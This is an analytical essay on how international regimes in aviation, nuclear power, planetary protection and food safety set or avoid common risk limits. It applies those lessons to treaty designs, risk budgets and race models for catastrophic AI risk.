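The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the technical standards for international flights and has set a numerical limit on collision risk in shared airspace. Aircraft cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically. Halving that distance adds six cruising levels, so more aircraft can fly at heights where they burn less fuel, but it also leaves less margin for error. According to ICAO (2008), regions that make the change must check their collision risk against a common "target level of safety".

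The target is five fatal accidents per billion flight hours, which is separate from the one-in-a-billion design target for aircraft systems. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year in such airspace and had accidents at exactly the target rate, there would be one fatal accident every four years on average. NLR (2007), the Dutch aerospace laboratory, applied the target to Africa and the Indian Ocean and used a tighter limit of 2.5 per billion for technical risk, which comes from equipment that fails to hold an aircraft at its assigned height. The full five per billion also covers mistakes by pilots and controllers.

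The published figures suggest that the limit has worked. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) estimated that in 2023 the technical risk in that airspace was 0.1 per billion flight hours and the operational risk was 1.4 per billion, which together are less than a third of the limit. Analysts can estimate these risks without waiting for a crash because aircraft stray from their assigned heights far more often than they collide.

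States also had similar reasons to want the limit. A collision kills people on both aircraft, so no country could accept a higher risk for its own passengers alone. And the limit came with the extra cruising levels, which every airline wanted.

However, it covers only a small part of aviation safety. According to *FHA*, a manual on deriving safety targets for air navigation, the figure applies separately to each dimension in which aircraft can lose separation, so three dimensions would allow 15 fatal accidents per billion hours. The manual also finds "many gaps and inconsistencies" among the targets for other accidents, such as collisions on runways.

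#### Each state's own acceptable level

ICAO required each state to set its own "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation as a whole, using indicators and targets the state selected, rather than choosing a number itself. This looks like an easy way to accommodate different tolerances, since states did not have to agree with one another.

Many states found that they could not set an acceptable level of aviation safety. *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety* (2018), an ICAO working paper from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union and others, describes the difficulties. A state that tracked several indicators had to decide whether its aviation was still acceptable if, for example, it missed one target out of six. It also had to decide whether some indicators should count for more than others, and whether to excuse a bad year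 that it could not have prevented. Some states simplified matters by choosing a single accident or fatality rate, but then faced "political sensitivity in having to express an 'acceptable' accident rate".

Others had turned the acceptable level into a process, in which they periodically reviewed their safety record and judged whether their measures were working. The governments' paper conceded that this left the fundamental question unanswered and suggested that ICAO might avoid the word "acceptable".

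ICAO has since given up the requirement, telling its members in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) that "more foundational" rules on managing safety performance would replace it from 26 November 2026. These governments had decades of accident statistics and a familiar technology. A government asked to publish an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe would have neither advantage and would face greater political difficulty.

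#### Declared departures

New standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) take effect unless a majority of states disapprove, and ICAO counts silence as consent. But a state that disagrees with a standard can depart from it by notifying ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the organisation. ICAO therefore describes its standards as having "conditional binding force".

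In its notice, the state must classify the difference as more exacting than the standard, different in character, or less protective. States with stricter rules must also file a notice, because their rules may apply to foreign aircraft in their airspace. ICAO sends the notices to all other members.

Countries can refuse entry to aircraft from a state with laxer safety standards. Normally they must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness, but Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, explains that this duty does not apply if the issuing state's standards fall below ICAO's. Under Article 40, reproduced in *Chicago Conference* (2013), an aircraft whose certificate records such a shortfall may enter another country only with that country's permission. A government can thus tolerate more risk at home, but its aircraft then lose automatic access to foreign airports.

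The arrangement depends on states reporting honestly and on time. ICAO's governing bodies have "repeatedly noted" that the notices are not as prompt or current as they should be. A foreign regulator that relies on an old notice may admit an aircraft it would otherwise refuse.

### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, adopted in 1994 in response to the Chernobyl accident, sets no limit on the probability of a meltdown. Its preamble commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" rather than "detailed safety standards".

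The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to license their nuclear power plants and keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. They must also assess each plant's safety before construction and throughout its life. Article 15 requires radiation exposure from normal operation to stay as low as reasonably achievable and within "prescribed national dose limits", so each state sets its own limits.

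American officials explained this in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the papers that President Clinton sent to the Senate for its consent. They called the treaty an "incentive convention". States with weak regulators could join early and improve over time, under pressure from regular reports and reviews. The United States particularly wanted to influence countries that ran older Soviet-designed reactors, which it considered more dangerous than recent designs. A strict numerical limit would probably have kept those countries out, since they could hardly have met it without closing plants they relied on for electricity. The treaty does tell states to shut down a plant they cannot upgrade, but lets them consider energy supply and economic effects when choosing the date.

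The parties report on their own plants at least every three years and question one another about the reports. A state that plans a new plant must consult neighbours the plant could affect, though they cannot veto it. If they ask, the state must also give them enough information to assess the danger to their own territory.

#### The Swiss amendment

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland tried to make the treaty stricter. Its proposal of December 2013, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused "long-term off-site contamination". States would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants when looking for improvements. The proposal set no numerical limits, but it would have been legally binding.

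In the spring of 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. A working group under the Argentine ambassador Rafael Grossi then met eight times. When the conference opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015, Grossi told the delegates that consensus on the amendment was impossible.

The United States and Russia had opposed the amendment, according to diplomats interviewed for *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Existing plants were the main obstacle. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, and Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said that many countries feared the cost of upgrading theirs. He also said, in World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, that too many countries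 could not have ratified the amendment "for domestic reasons". Opponents also argued that ratification would take years and that a stricter treaty might deter countries that were already reluctant to submit to reviews.

It is hard to tell from the opponents' votes how far their tolerance of nuclear risk differed from Switzerland's. A government with old reactors, one with a hostile parliament and one that already considered its plants safe enough would all have voted against the text.

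The parties unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of voting. It kept most of the Swiss aim for new plants, including avoiding releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants, it asks for safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which leaves each state to decide what it can afford. Wanner called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own agency, ENSI. But in another statement, quoted by Bloomberg, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

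Stricter governments took stronger measures at home. In July 2014 the European Union had ordered its regulators to show how operators could upgrade old reactors. Some industry estimates cited by Bloomberg put French spending on safety upgrades at about four times the American level. The treaty accommodated both countries because it didn't require either to match the other.

#### How the treaty has held up

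The convention has kept growing. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), on that April's review meeting, counts 98 parties, 37 of them with nuclear plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. The parties asked one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. Thirteen parties submitted no national report. None of them has a nuclear power plant, so their participation matters least, but the parties at the meeting were still concerned about it.

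According to the same summary, the national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the Vienna principles. This is modest evidence, because governments write the reports about themselves and have no common figure for measuring a shortfall. One party also told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a plant (Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine) through armed conflict. Some other parties disputed its account, and the review could not restore its control of the plant.

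### Planetary protection

In the early 1960s, scientists worried that spacecraft would carry bacteria to Mars. If a later mission found microbes there, biologists might not be able to tell whether they came from Mars or Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, used probabilities to address the problem.

In 1964 COSPAR recommended that a lander should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism, and that a spacecraft meant only to fly past or orbit a planet should have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting it by accident. A few years later COSPAR added an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that all countries' missions together would contaminate a planet during the period of biological exploration.

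The early figures drew on work by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. They started from a chance of failure that they thought science could accept, estimated how many missions would fly before biologists finished their work, and calculated how clean each spacecraft had to be. They had to choose that chance by judgement because there was no record of contaminated planets to derive it from. Scientists could have defended a limit ten times looser or stricter with much the same arguments.

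To check a mission against the limit, engineers multiplied several factors:

chance of contamination ≈ microbes aboard × chance of surviving the journey × chance of getting out of the spacecraft × chance of growing

Suppose a lander carries 10,000 microbes, 1% of them survive the journey, and 1% of the survivors reach the soil. On average, one living microbe reaches the soil, so the risk of contamination is about equal to the chance that a microbe can grow on Mars. If that chance is 1 in a million, the risk is a thousandth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, but if it is 1 in 10, the risk is 100 times the limit.

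Engineers could control the first factor. NASA baked its two Viking landers at about 112°C for more than a day before launching them in 1975. But nobody could measure the chance of growth. The Viking planners assumed it was 1 in a million. In 1978, using Viking's results, an American expert committee put it below 1 in 10 billion for most of the Martian surface. That revision made the estimated risk at least 10,000 times smaller, although the spacecraft and the scientists' tolerance had not changed.

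In 1984, COSPAR largely stopped calculating the probability of contamination and instead sorted missions by destination and purpose, with set precautions for each category. Under a later rule, a Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores, roughly the level on the Viking landers before they were sterilized with heat. Technicians can check this by wiping the spacecraft's surfaces and culturing the samples, without having to judge whether there is life on Mars.

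COSPAR still required each mission to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, to keep the probability of contaminating that ocean below 1 in 10,000. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised multiplying factors whose values nobody knew. It recommended a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether organisms from Earth could find the nutrients they would need.

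None of these figures is legally binding by itself. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but it sets no numerical limit and does not mention COSPAR. National space agencies mostly follow COSPAR's guidance because their own scientists want uncontaminated planets to study and because foreign partners expect it. A country may apply stricter limits to its own missions, and if it applies laxer ones, it faces no penalty beyond criticism.

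During the Cold War, American scientists doubted that Soviet probes were as clean as the guidance required, and they had no way to check. Private missions have since added another weakness, because the operator may not know everything that is aboard. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. An American non-profit had put them aboard without telling the lander's operator. The rules for the Moon are loose and the animals could not have grown there, but hiding them on a flight to Mars would have been much more serious.

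### Food and plant safety

Countries disagree openly about food safety. Behrens and Özcan report that countries adopt the guidelines of the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards under two United Nations agencies, "with significant variation". These differences affect trade because a strict rule on pesticide residues or animal disease also keeps out foreign competitors. An importing government may therefore present a rule as a safety measure when its real purpose is to protect its farmers.

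The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), in force since 1995, lets each member choose its own "appropriate level of protection" instead of setting a common level of safety. The treaty's definitions equate this with what many members call the "acceptable level of risk". A member can assume that its rules comply if they follow the international standards, and it may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification.

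A stricter member accepts three main constraints. It must base its rules on an assessment of the risks. It must avoid demanding arbitrarily different levels of protection in comparable situations if the differences discriminate against other countries or disguise a restriction on trade. And its rules must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. A laxer member can protect its own consumers less, but its exporters must still follow the importing country's rules or show that their own methods protect just as well.

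#### Australian salmon

A dispute between Canada and Australia shows how these constraints work. In 1975 Australia restricted imports of uncooked salmon to protect its own trout and salmon from foreign diseases, which effectively banned fresh, chilled and frozen Canadian salmon. Canada complained in 1995, when the new agreement was in force.

Australia was already studying the risk, and a draft assessment in 1995 concluded that it could admit ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions. The final version, in December 1996, covered about two dozen disease agents and recommended keeping the ban. Australia described its tolerance in words, as a "very conservative" level of protection that brought the risk close to zero but did not demand zero.

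A WTO panel and then the Appellate Body, the organisation's highest tribunal, ruled against Australia in 1998. The judges held that Australia, like any member, had the right to choose its own level of protection, even zero risk. But they criticised the reasoning that led from the chosen level to the ban.

Australia's assessment had identified the diseases and the damage they could do, but had shown only that they might arrive. The treaty required Australia to evaluate how likely this was. The assessment had also failed to compare how much different precautions, such as removing the heads and guts, would reduce the likelihood. The tribunal accepted that a government could express likelihood in words instead of numbers.

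Australia had also treated similar risks differently. It admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for use as bait, although the evidence suggested these were at least as likely as dead salmon to bring in disease. The judges concluded that the salmon ban was a disguised restriction on trade, partly because of the unexplained change between the draft and final assessments.

The tribunal also ruled that a member need not state its level of protection as a number, but cannot describe it so loosely that nobody could tell whether a milder measure would achieve it. Much of the language in AI companies' safety frameworks, such as a promise to keep risks "acceptable", might fail that test.

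In 1999 Australia reassessed the risk and admitted Canadian salmon under conditions, including limits on the size and form of the cuts. Canada complained again, and in 2000 a second panel found that the assessment did not support some of the conditions. The panel also objected to a separate ban by the state of Tasmania. The two governments settled in May 2000. Canada gained access to the market after nearly five years of litigation, and Australia kept its low tolerance for risk. Its biosecurity goal is still to reduce risk to a very low level, but not to zero.

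#### Beef and the price of strictness

The European Union lost a similar case in 1998 over its ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, because it had no adequate risk assessment to support the ban. When it refused to lift the ban, the WTO authorised the United States and Canada to impose retaliatory tariffs worth $116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year respectively.

In a 2009 compromise with the United States, the European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and opened a larger quota for beef produced without the hormones. European governments had in effect given more market access in exchange for keeping their stricter standard. The sums were small for economies of that size. The governments had no similar way to change what American consumers ate.

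### When states could agree on a number

The four fields compare as follows.

| Field | Common numerical limit | Who sets the level | What a stricter state can do | What a laxer state faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Yes for collisions, none for overall safety | ICAO for collisions, each state for the rest | Declare a higher standard and apply it in its airspace | Other states may refuse its aircraft |
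| Nuclear power | None | Each state | Regulate its own plants more tightly | Questions from other parties |
| Planetary protection | Yes, though mostly replaced by fixed precautions | Scientists in COSPAR | Clean its own spacecraft more thoroughly | Criticism |
| Food and plant safety | None on overall risk | Each WTO member | Block imports, if a risk assessment supports it | Importing countries' rules |

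The aviation collision target and some Codex limits on chemicals in food are risk thresholds defined internationally. For reactor accidents, the binding treaty deliberately leaves the level to each government. Advocates of international AI limits sometimes overstate these precedents. The International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the 2025 Paris summit, wrongly includes civil nuclear power among the many high-risk industries that it says define their risk thresholds internationally.

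States kept using a shared numerical risk limit only where analysts could keep checking the risk against it. Aircraft produce new records of height errors every year, so regulators can see whether the risk is moving towards the limit. COSPAR agreed on an acceptable probability of contaminating Mars, but its experts could not measure one of the main factors, so they replaced most of the calculation with a count of spores on spacecraft. AI developers similarly test for capabilities because they cannot estimate the harm directly.

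Nuclear regulators can calculate the chance of core damage, and several set limits on it at home, so measurement alone does not explain the pattern. How evenly the burden is shared seems to matter at least as much. The collision limit imposed broadly similar duties on everyone and made a benefit available to all. In the 1960s only two countries were sending spacecraft to Mars, and scientists in both wanted to find it uncontaminated. The Swiss amendment, by contrast, would have cost a country with new reactors very little and one with many old reactors a great deal. Its failure suggests that avoiding numbers is not enough to win agreement when costs are so uneven.

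The choice of negotiators may also have mattered. Scientists in COSPAR could accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 without defending the figure to voters, and the possible loss was mainly to science. Ministers who publish an acceptable accident rate are stating how many citizens may die, and several governments in ICAO were uncomfortable doing this even for ordinary crashes.

Where states left the safety level open, they agreed on how a government must reach and defend its decision. The SPS Agreement is the strictest, because a tribunal can examine a state's risk assessment and compare how the state treats different dangers. That comparison exposed the weakness in Australia's case without forcing the country to accept more disease. The nuclear convention relies on questions from other governments, a gentler approach that has kept nearly all countries with reactors as members. Neither procedure would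 bring two states with different tolerances to the same decision.

States with different tolerances could accept the difference largely because a strict state could still protect itself. Australia can block salmon imports, and an aviation regulator can turn away substandard aircraft. Switzerland can upgrade its own reactors, but this protects it only partly from nuclear accidents. Austrians voted against nuclear power in 1978, yet a radioactive cloud from the Czech plant at Temelín, near their border, could still reach them.

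Planetary protection is the exception, because Mars has no border where a strict country could stop microbes from another country's spacecraft. A single contaminated lander could ruin Mars for biological research, even for countries that sterilised their own spacecraft thoroughly. Strict states would be equally exposed to a global AI catastrophe, and they would lose far more than a field of research.

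## What form could an agreement on AI risk take?

Suppose a bold state lets its developers run a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, a middle state allows 1 in 1,000, and a cautious state allows 1 in 100,000. If each state's developers reach its limit, people in all three states face a total risk of 1.100% a year. If the cautious state banned advanced AI, the total would fall only to 1.099%, so its citizens would give up the benefits of their own AI industry and still face almost the same risk.

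*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. This can happen even among states with the same risk tolerance, because any of them may misjudge a system. If five governments each had a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them allowed it would be 41%.

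### Whose limit would apply

An agreement helps the cautious state only if it changes what the bold state does. The table compares several rules. The limit covers all of a state's developers together, and a state whose own tolerance is stricter than the limit follows its own tolerance.

| Rule | Agreed yearly limit for each state | Total yearly risk if all three comply | Who has most reason to stay out |
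|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | None | 1.1% | |
| Strictest state's limit | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | Bold state, then middle state |
| Laxest state's limit | 1 in 100 | 1.1% | Cautious state, which gains nothing |
| Common floor at the middle level | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | Bold state |
| Majority vote | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | Bold state |
| Veto for every exposed state | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | Bold state, then middle state |
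| Payment for a stricter limit | Negotiable | 0.003% to 1.1% | Any state that expects others to pay |

The cautious state should want the strictest limit that the bold state will actually keep, even if that limit is 100 times looser than its own. If a stricter limit leads the bold state to leave the agreement, the total risk returns to about 1%, however carefully the other two states behave. A limit of 1 in 1,000 that the bold state keeps would bring the total down to 0.2%.

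Adopting the laxest limit would keep the most risk-tolerant state in the agreement without restraining it. It could also raise the risk, because developers in the other two states could cite the treaty when asking their governments for looser rules. If all three states moved to a limit of 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 3%.

Anterola and colleagues recommend a common floor for AI companies and a shared way to measure whether each company meets it. They worry that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. A floor at 1 in 1,000 would relieve the same pressure on the middle state. It would also let the cautious state set stricter rules for its own developers, but those rules would give it little protection from risks created abroad. It would still face about 200 times the risk it allows its own developers to create.

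In a majority vote, the state with the middle risk tolerance decides, because it can side with the cautious state against a looser limit and with the bold state against a stricter one. An outvoted bold state can leave the agreement and keep using its computing clusters as before, but an outvoted cautious state that leaves is still exposed to the risks other states take. Negotiators would also have to agree on how to allocate votes. One vote per state would give the majority to countries that import AI, while votes in proportion to computing power would give it to the United States alone.

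A global catastrophe exposes every state, so the seemingly fair rule of giving exposed states a veto would let any state block an AI system. If 190 states each had an independent 1% chance of blocking a given system, only about 15% of systems would pass. Some governments might also threaten a veto to sell their consent.

#### Paying for a stricter limit

Suppose that lowering the acceptable risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would cost the bold state $90 billion a year in lost benefits. If the middle state valued the extra safety at $50 billion a year and the cautious state valued it at $60 billion, they could together pay the bold state enough to accept. But each would prefer the other to pay, and neither would value the safety enough to pay the whole sum alone. The bold state would also have a reason to exaggerate its losses, and other states might start dangerous projects in the hope of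 being paid to stop.

The bold state could instead share its benefits to persuade the cautious state to accept a looser limit. The break-even rule suggests how much it would have to share. Under that rule, a state accepts a risk of up to B / (B + L), where B is its benefit from AI and L is its loss from a catastrophe. A state that tolerates a risk of 1 in 100,000 therefore values the loss at about 100,000 times the benefit. To raise its limit to 1 in 1,000, its benefit would have to grow about a hundredfold. That might be possible for a country that now expects almost nothing from AI, but not for a rich country whose limit is strict because it puts enormous weight on future generations.

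In their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining. One proposal they describe, by Robert Trager and others, would create an international body to certify that states meet common standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These restrictions would make leaving more expensive, but only if the largest markets took part. A risk-tolerant state with a big enough economy could form a rival bloc.

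### Dividing a total risk budget

Even if every state stays in, a limit on each developer does not limit the total. If ten developers each run a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk for ten years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Under a total risk budget, the parties agree how much total risk they will tolerate over a given period, then work out how much each developer may add. For example, to keep the total near 1% over ten years, each of ten developers would have to stay within 1 in 10,000 a year. With twenty developers, the limit would be 1 in 20,000 a year.

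The total risk is lower if developers share the same weakness. Suppose all ten rely on the same safety method, so that in a given year either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for each would then give a ten-year total of 1%. Adding the developers' risks together is still cautious, because the sum is never lower than the true total.

States would argue most about how to divide the risk budget. Equal shares for each developer would reward a company for splitting itself in two. Allocating shares first come, first served would reward the fastest developers and encourage the race the treaty was meant to slow. Giving shares to states would avoid some of these problems, but the result would depend heavily on the formula. If the world's budget were a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, dividing it in proportion to computing power would allow the United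 States about 1 in 1,300. Dividing it in proportion to population would allow the United States about 1 in 25,000 and India more than four times as much.

The parties could also make the shares tradable, as some governments do with permits to emit carbon dioxide. The same budget could be divided into 1,000 permits, each covering a one-in-a-million yearly risk. Developers who expected large benefits could buy permits from countries with no use for them, so people who bear the risk would receive some of the gains. A cautious state could buy 100 permits and leave them unused. This would cut the world's permitted risk by a tenth, far more than the state could achieve by regulating its own developers.

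However, trading requires someone to determine how many permits a system needs, and current estimates of catastrophic risk are too rough for that. A developer that persuaded its assessor to halve the estimate would halve what it pays for permits. The parties would also need to reserve part of the risk budget for secret projects and states outside the treaty. If outsiders added a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, they would use up half the budget before any member had released a system.

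A constant yearly risk adds up over time, so a state that wanted to keep the total within 1% forever would need the yearly allowance to keep falling. For example, the allowance could start at 0.5% and halve every year after that. This schedule would suit a bold state that wanted to move quickly, if it believed that later systems would be much safer.

### Why a state might race anyway

The comparison of rules assumed that the bold state would leave a treaty too strict for it. Economists and philosophers have used simple games to study when a developer or a state would continue developing AI despite the danger.

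#### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

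When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the other team would do better by cutting its own and overtaking. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the safety level is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. With half the enmity, the safety level doubles and the chance of disaster falls to 80%.

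Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk in the model. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is total. Two teams that know neither team's capability choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the safety level equals the gap between them, which averages one-third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Adding competitors also raises the risk. Five teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

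#### When the danger restrains both sides

In the 2016 model, disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Its two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, which is assumed to carry a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both consider loss of control bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each will pause whatever the other does. If they are less concerned, each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause, or both may race.

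In another, uneven case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement between the United States and China could run into this problem, since a pause that the leader finds easy could tempt the other to race. The authors argue that concern about AI is rising and that a pause is becoming more likely to serve states' own interests. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which may be a poor guide to how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two of the authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it can be controlled.

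*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms are in danger only when the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends profits for both. Both firms race when the danger is low and hold back without a treaty when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

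The model gives a rough idea of how much danger this takes. Firms that start level with safety research do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever if the yearly risk exceeds

(1 − g) × (α − β)

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If safety research moves at half their top speed and profits would grow by 10% a year, the figure is 5% a year. That is five times what even the bold state tolerates, so firms that cared only about profit would start to hold back much too late. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

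Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about whether rivals can trust each other to stop. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The paper studies firms in that position. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they race only up to a definite point. They may never stop if news of a stop travels slowly or if each suspects that its rival would carry on regardless, and disaster is then certain in the long run.

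Information increased danger in Armstrong and his co-authors' model because each team chose its safety level once, so it could use what it knew about a rival only to decide how many precautions to skip. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use information to reward restraint, which is why these results differ. But better monitoring can still backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. A treaty should therefore probably do more to reveal whether states are keeping to the limit than how far ahead each one is.

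People behave somewhat like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. The maximum risk from unsafe choices was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Participants' choices depended on their attitude to risk, their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind. If governments are similar, a state that seems risk-tolerant may become more careful once its rival slows down. But each participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant, so the experiment does not show how people behave when one player's recklessness can kill both.

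### How rivals loosen a limit

Competition can also make a limit on marginal risk less effective, even if every company complies. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to terrorists. If one company withdrew its model, terrorists could switch to another, so each company can truthfully report that its own marginal risk is close to zero. Together, the five models might still add a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe each year.

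In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic paused over a given model could therefore depend on how close its rivals were.

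Anterola and colleagues quote the company's description of safety as "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers. They find similar reasoning at Google DeepMind, which states that its measures will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection, and at OpenAI, which considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses marginal risk.

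The argument has some merit. If a careful company that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 shuts down, and its customers move to a careless rival that adds another 1 in 500 by serving them, the total risk rises. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will stop, including the careless one.

A treaty could remove much of the justification by binding the rivals too. It would also need a baseline that does not rise with each release, such as the level of risk on the date of signing. Certifiers could estimate the total risk added by the five equally dangerous models and assign a fifth of it to each company, so that no company could count its competitors' models as part of the baseline.

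### When nobody knows where the danger begins

States might cooperate more readily if they knew exactly how far AI could advance before it became catastrophic. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar idea about climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

The experimenters put people into groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. The players could make proposals and pledges before deciding, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

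When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups nearly always cooperated well enough to avoid the loss. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The payoffs explain why. If nine players have each given 15 chips and the threshold is certain, the tenth can save €15 by contributing 15 chips, which costs €6. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each extra chip within it reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The contributor gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, much less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. The group as a whole would gain €2 from the same chip, so everyone would be better off if they all contributed more.

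In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply once the uncertainty was small enough. With the payoffs above, a person gains by giving an expensive chip once the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would not change that incentive.

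AI resembles the version of the experiments in which cooperation collapsed, because nobody knows how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. The experiments suggest that evidence about where the danger begins would help an agreement more than evidence about how bad the disaster would be, but that moderate progress in testing might change nothing. A clear red line in a treaty would not fully solve the problem, because a government that doubted the danger began there would still be tempted to go a little further.

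In the game, generous players could make up for selfish ones. AI is harder in that respect, because one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than sources of greenhouse gases, so states may find the developers easier to monitor.

### Agreeing for different reasons

States can make the same decision about an AI system without agreeing on how risky it is or how much risk is acceptable. Suppose state A believes that a system carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and tolerates 1%, while state B believes the risk is 10% and tolerates 20%. Both would permit the system, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100.

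Joint testing could then break the agreement. If both states concluded the risk was 5%, A would refuse and B would still permit. They would make the same decision at any shared estimate below 1% or above 20%, and disagree in between. A government that wanted to preserve the treaty might even avoid learning more about the risk.

The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), he showed that when a group's members differ in both their probabilities and their values, the group generally cannot combine these into one consistent set and still follow every unanimous preference, unless it adopts one member's view.

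*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, 2004) responds that a group need not follow unanimity that depends on contradictory beliefs. In its example, two men want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them go ahead. The paper would require a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities. This weaker condition implies that the group should use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and, separately, a weighted average of their values.

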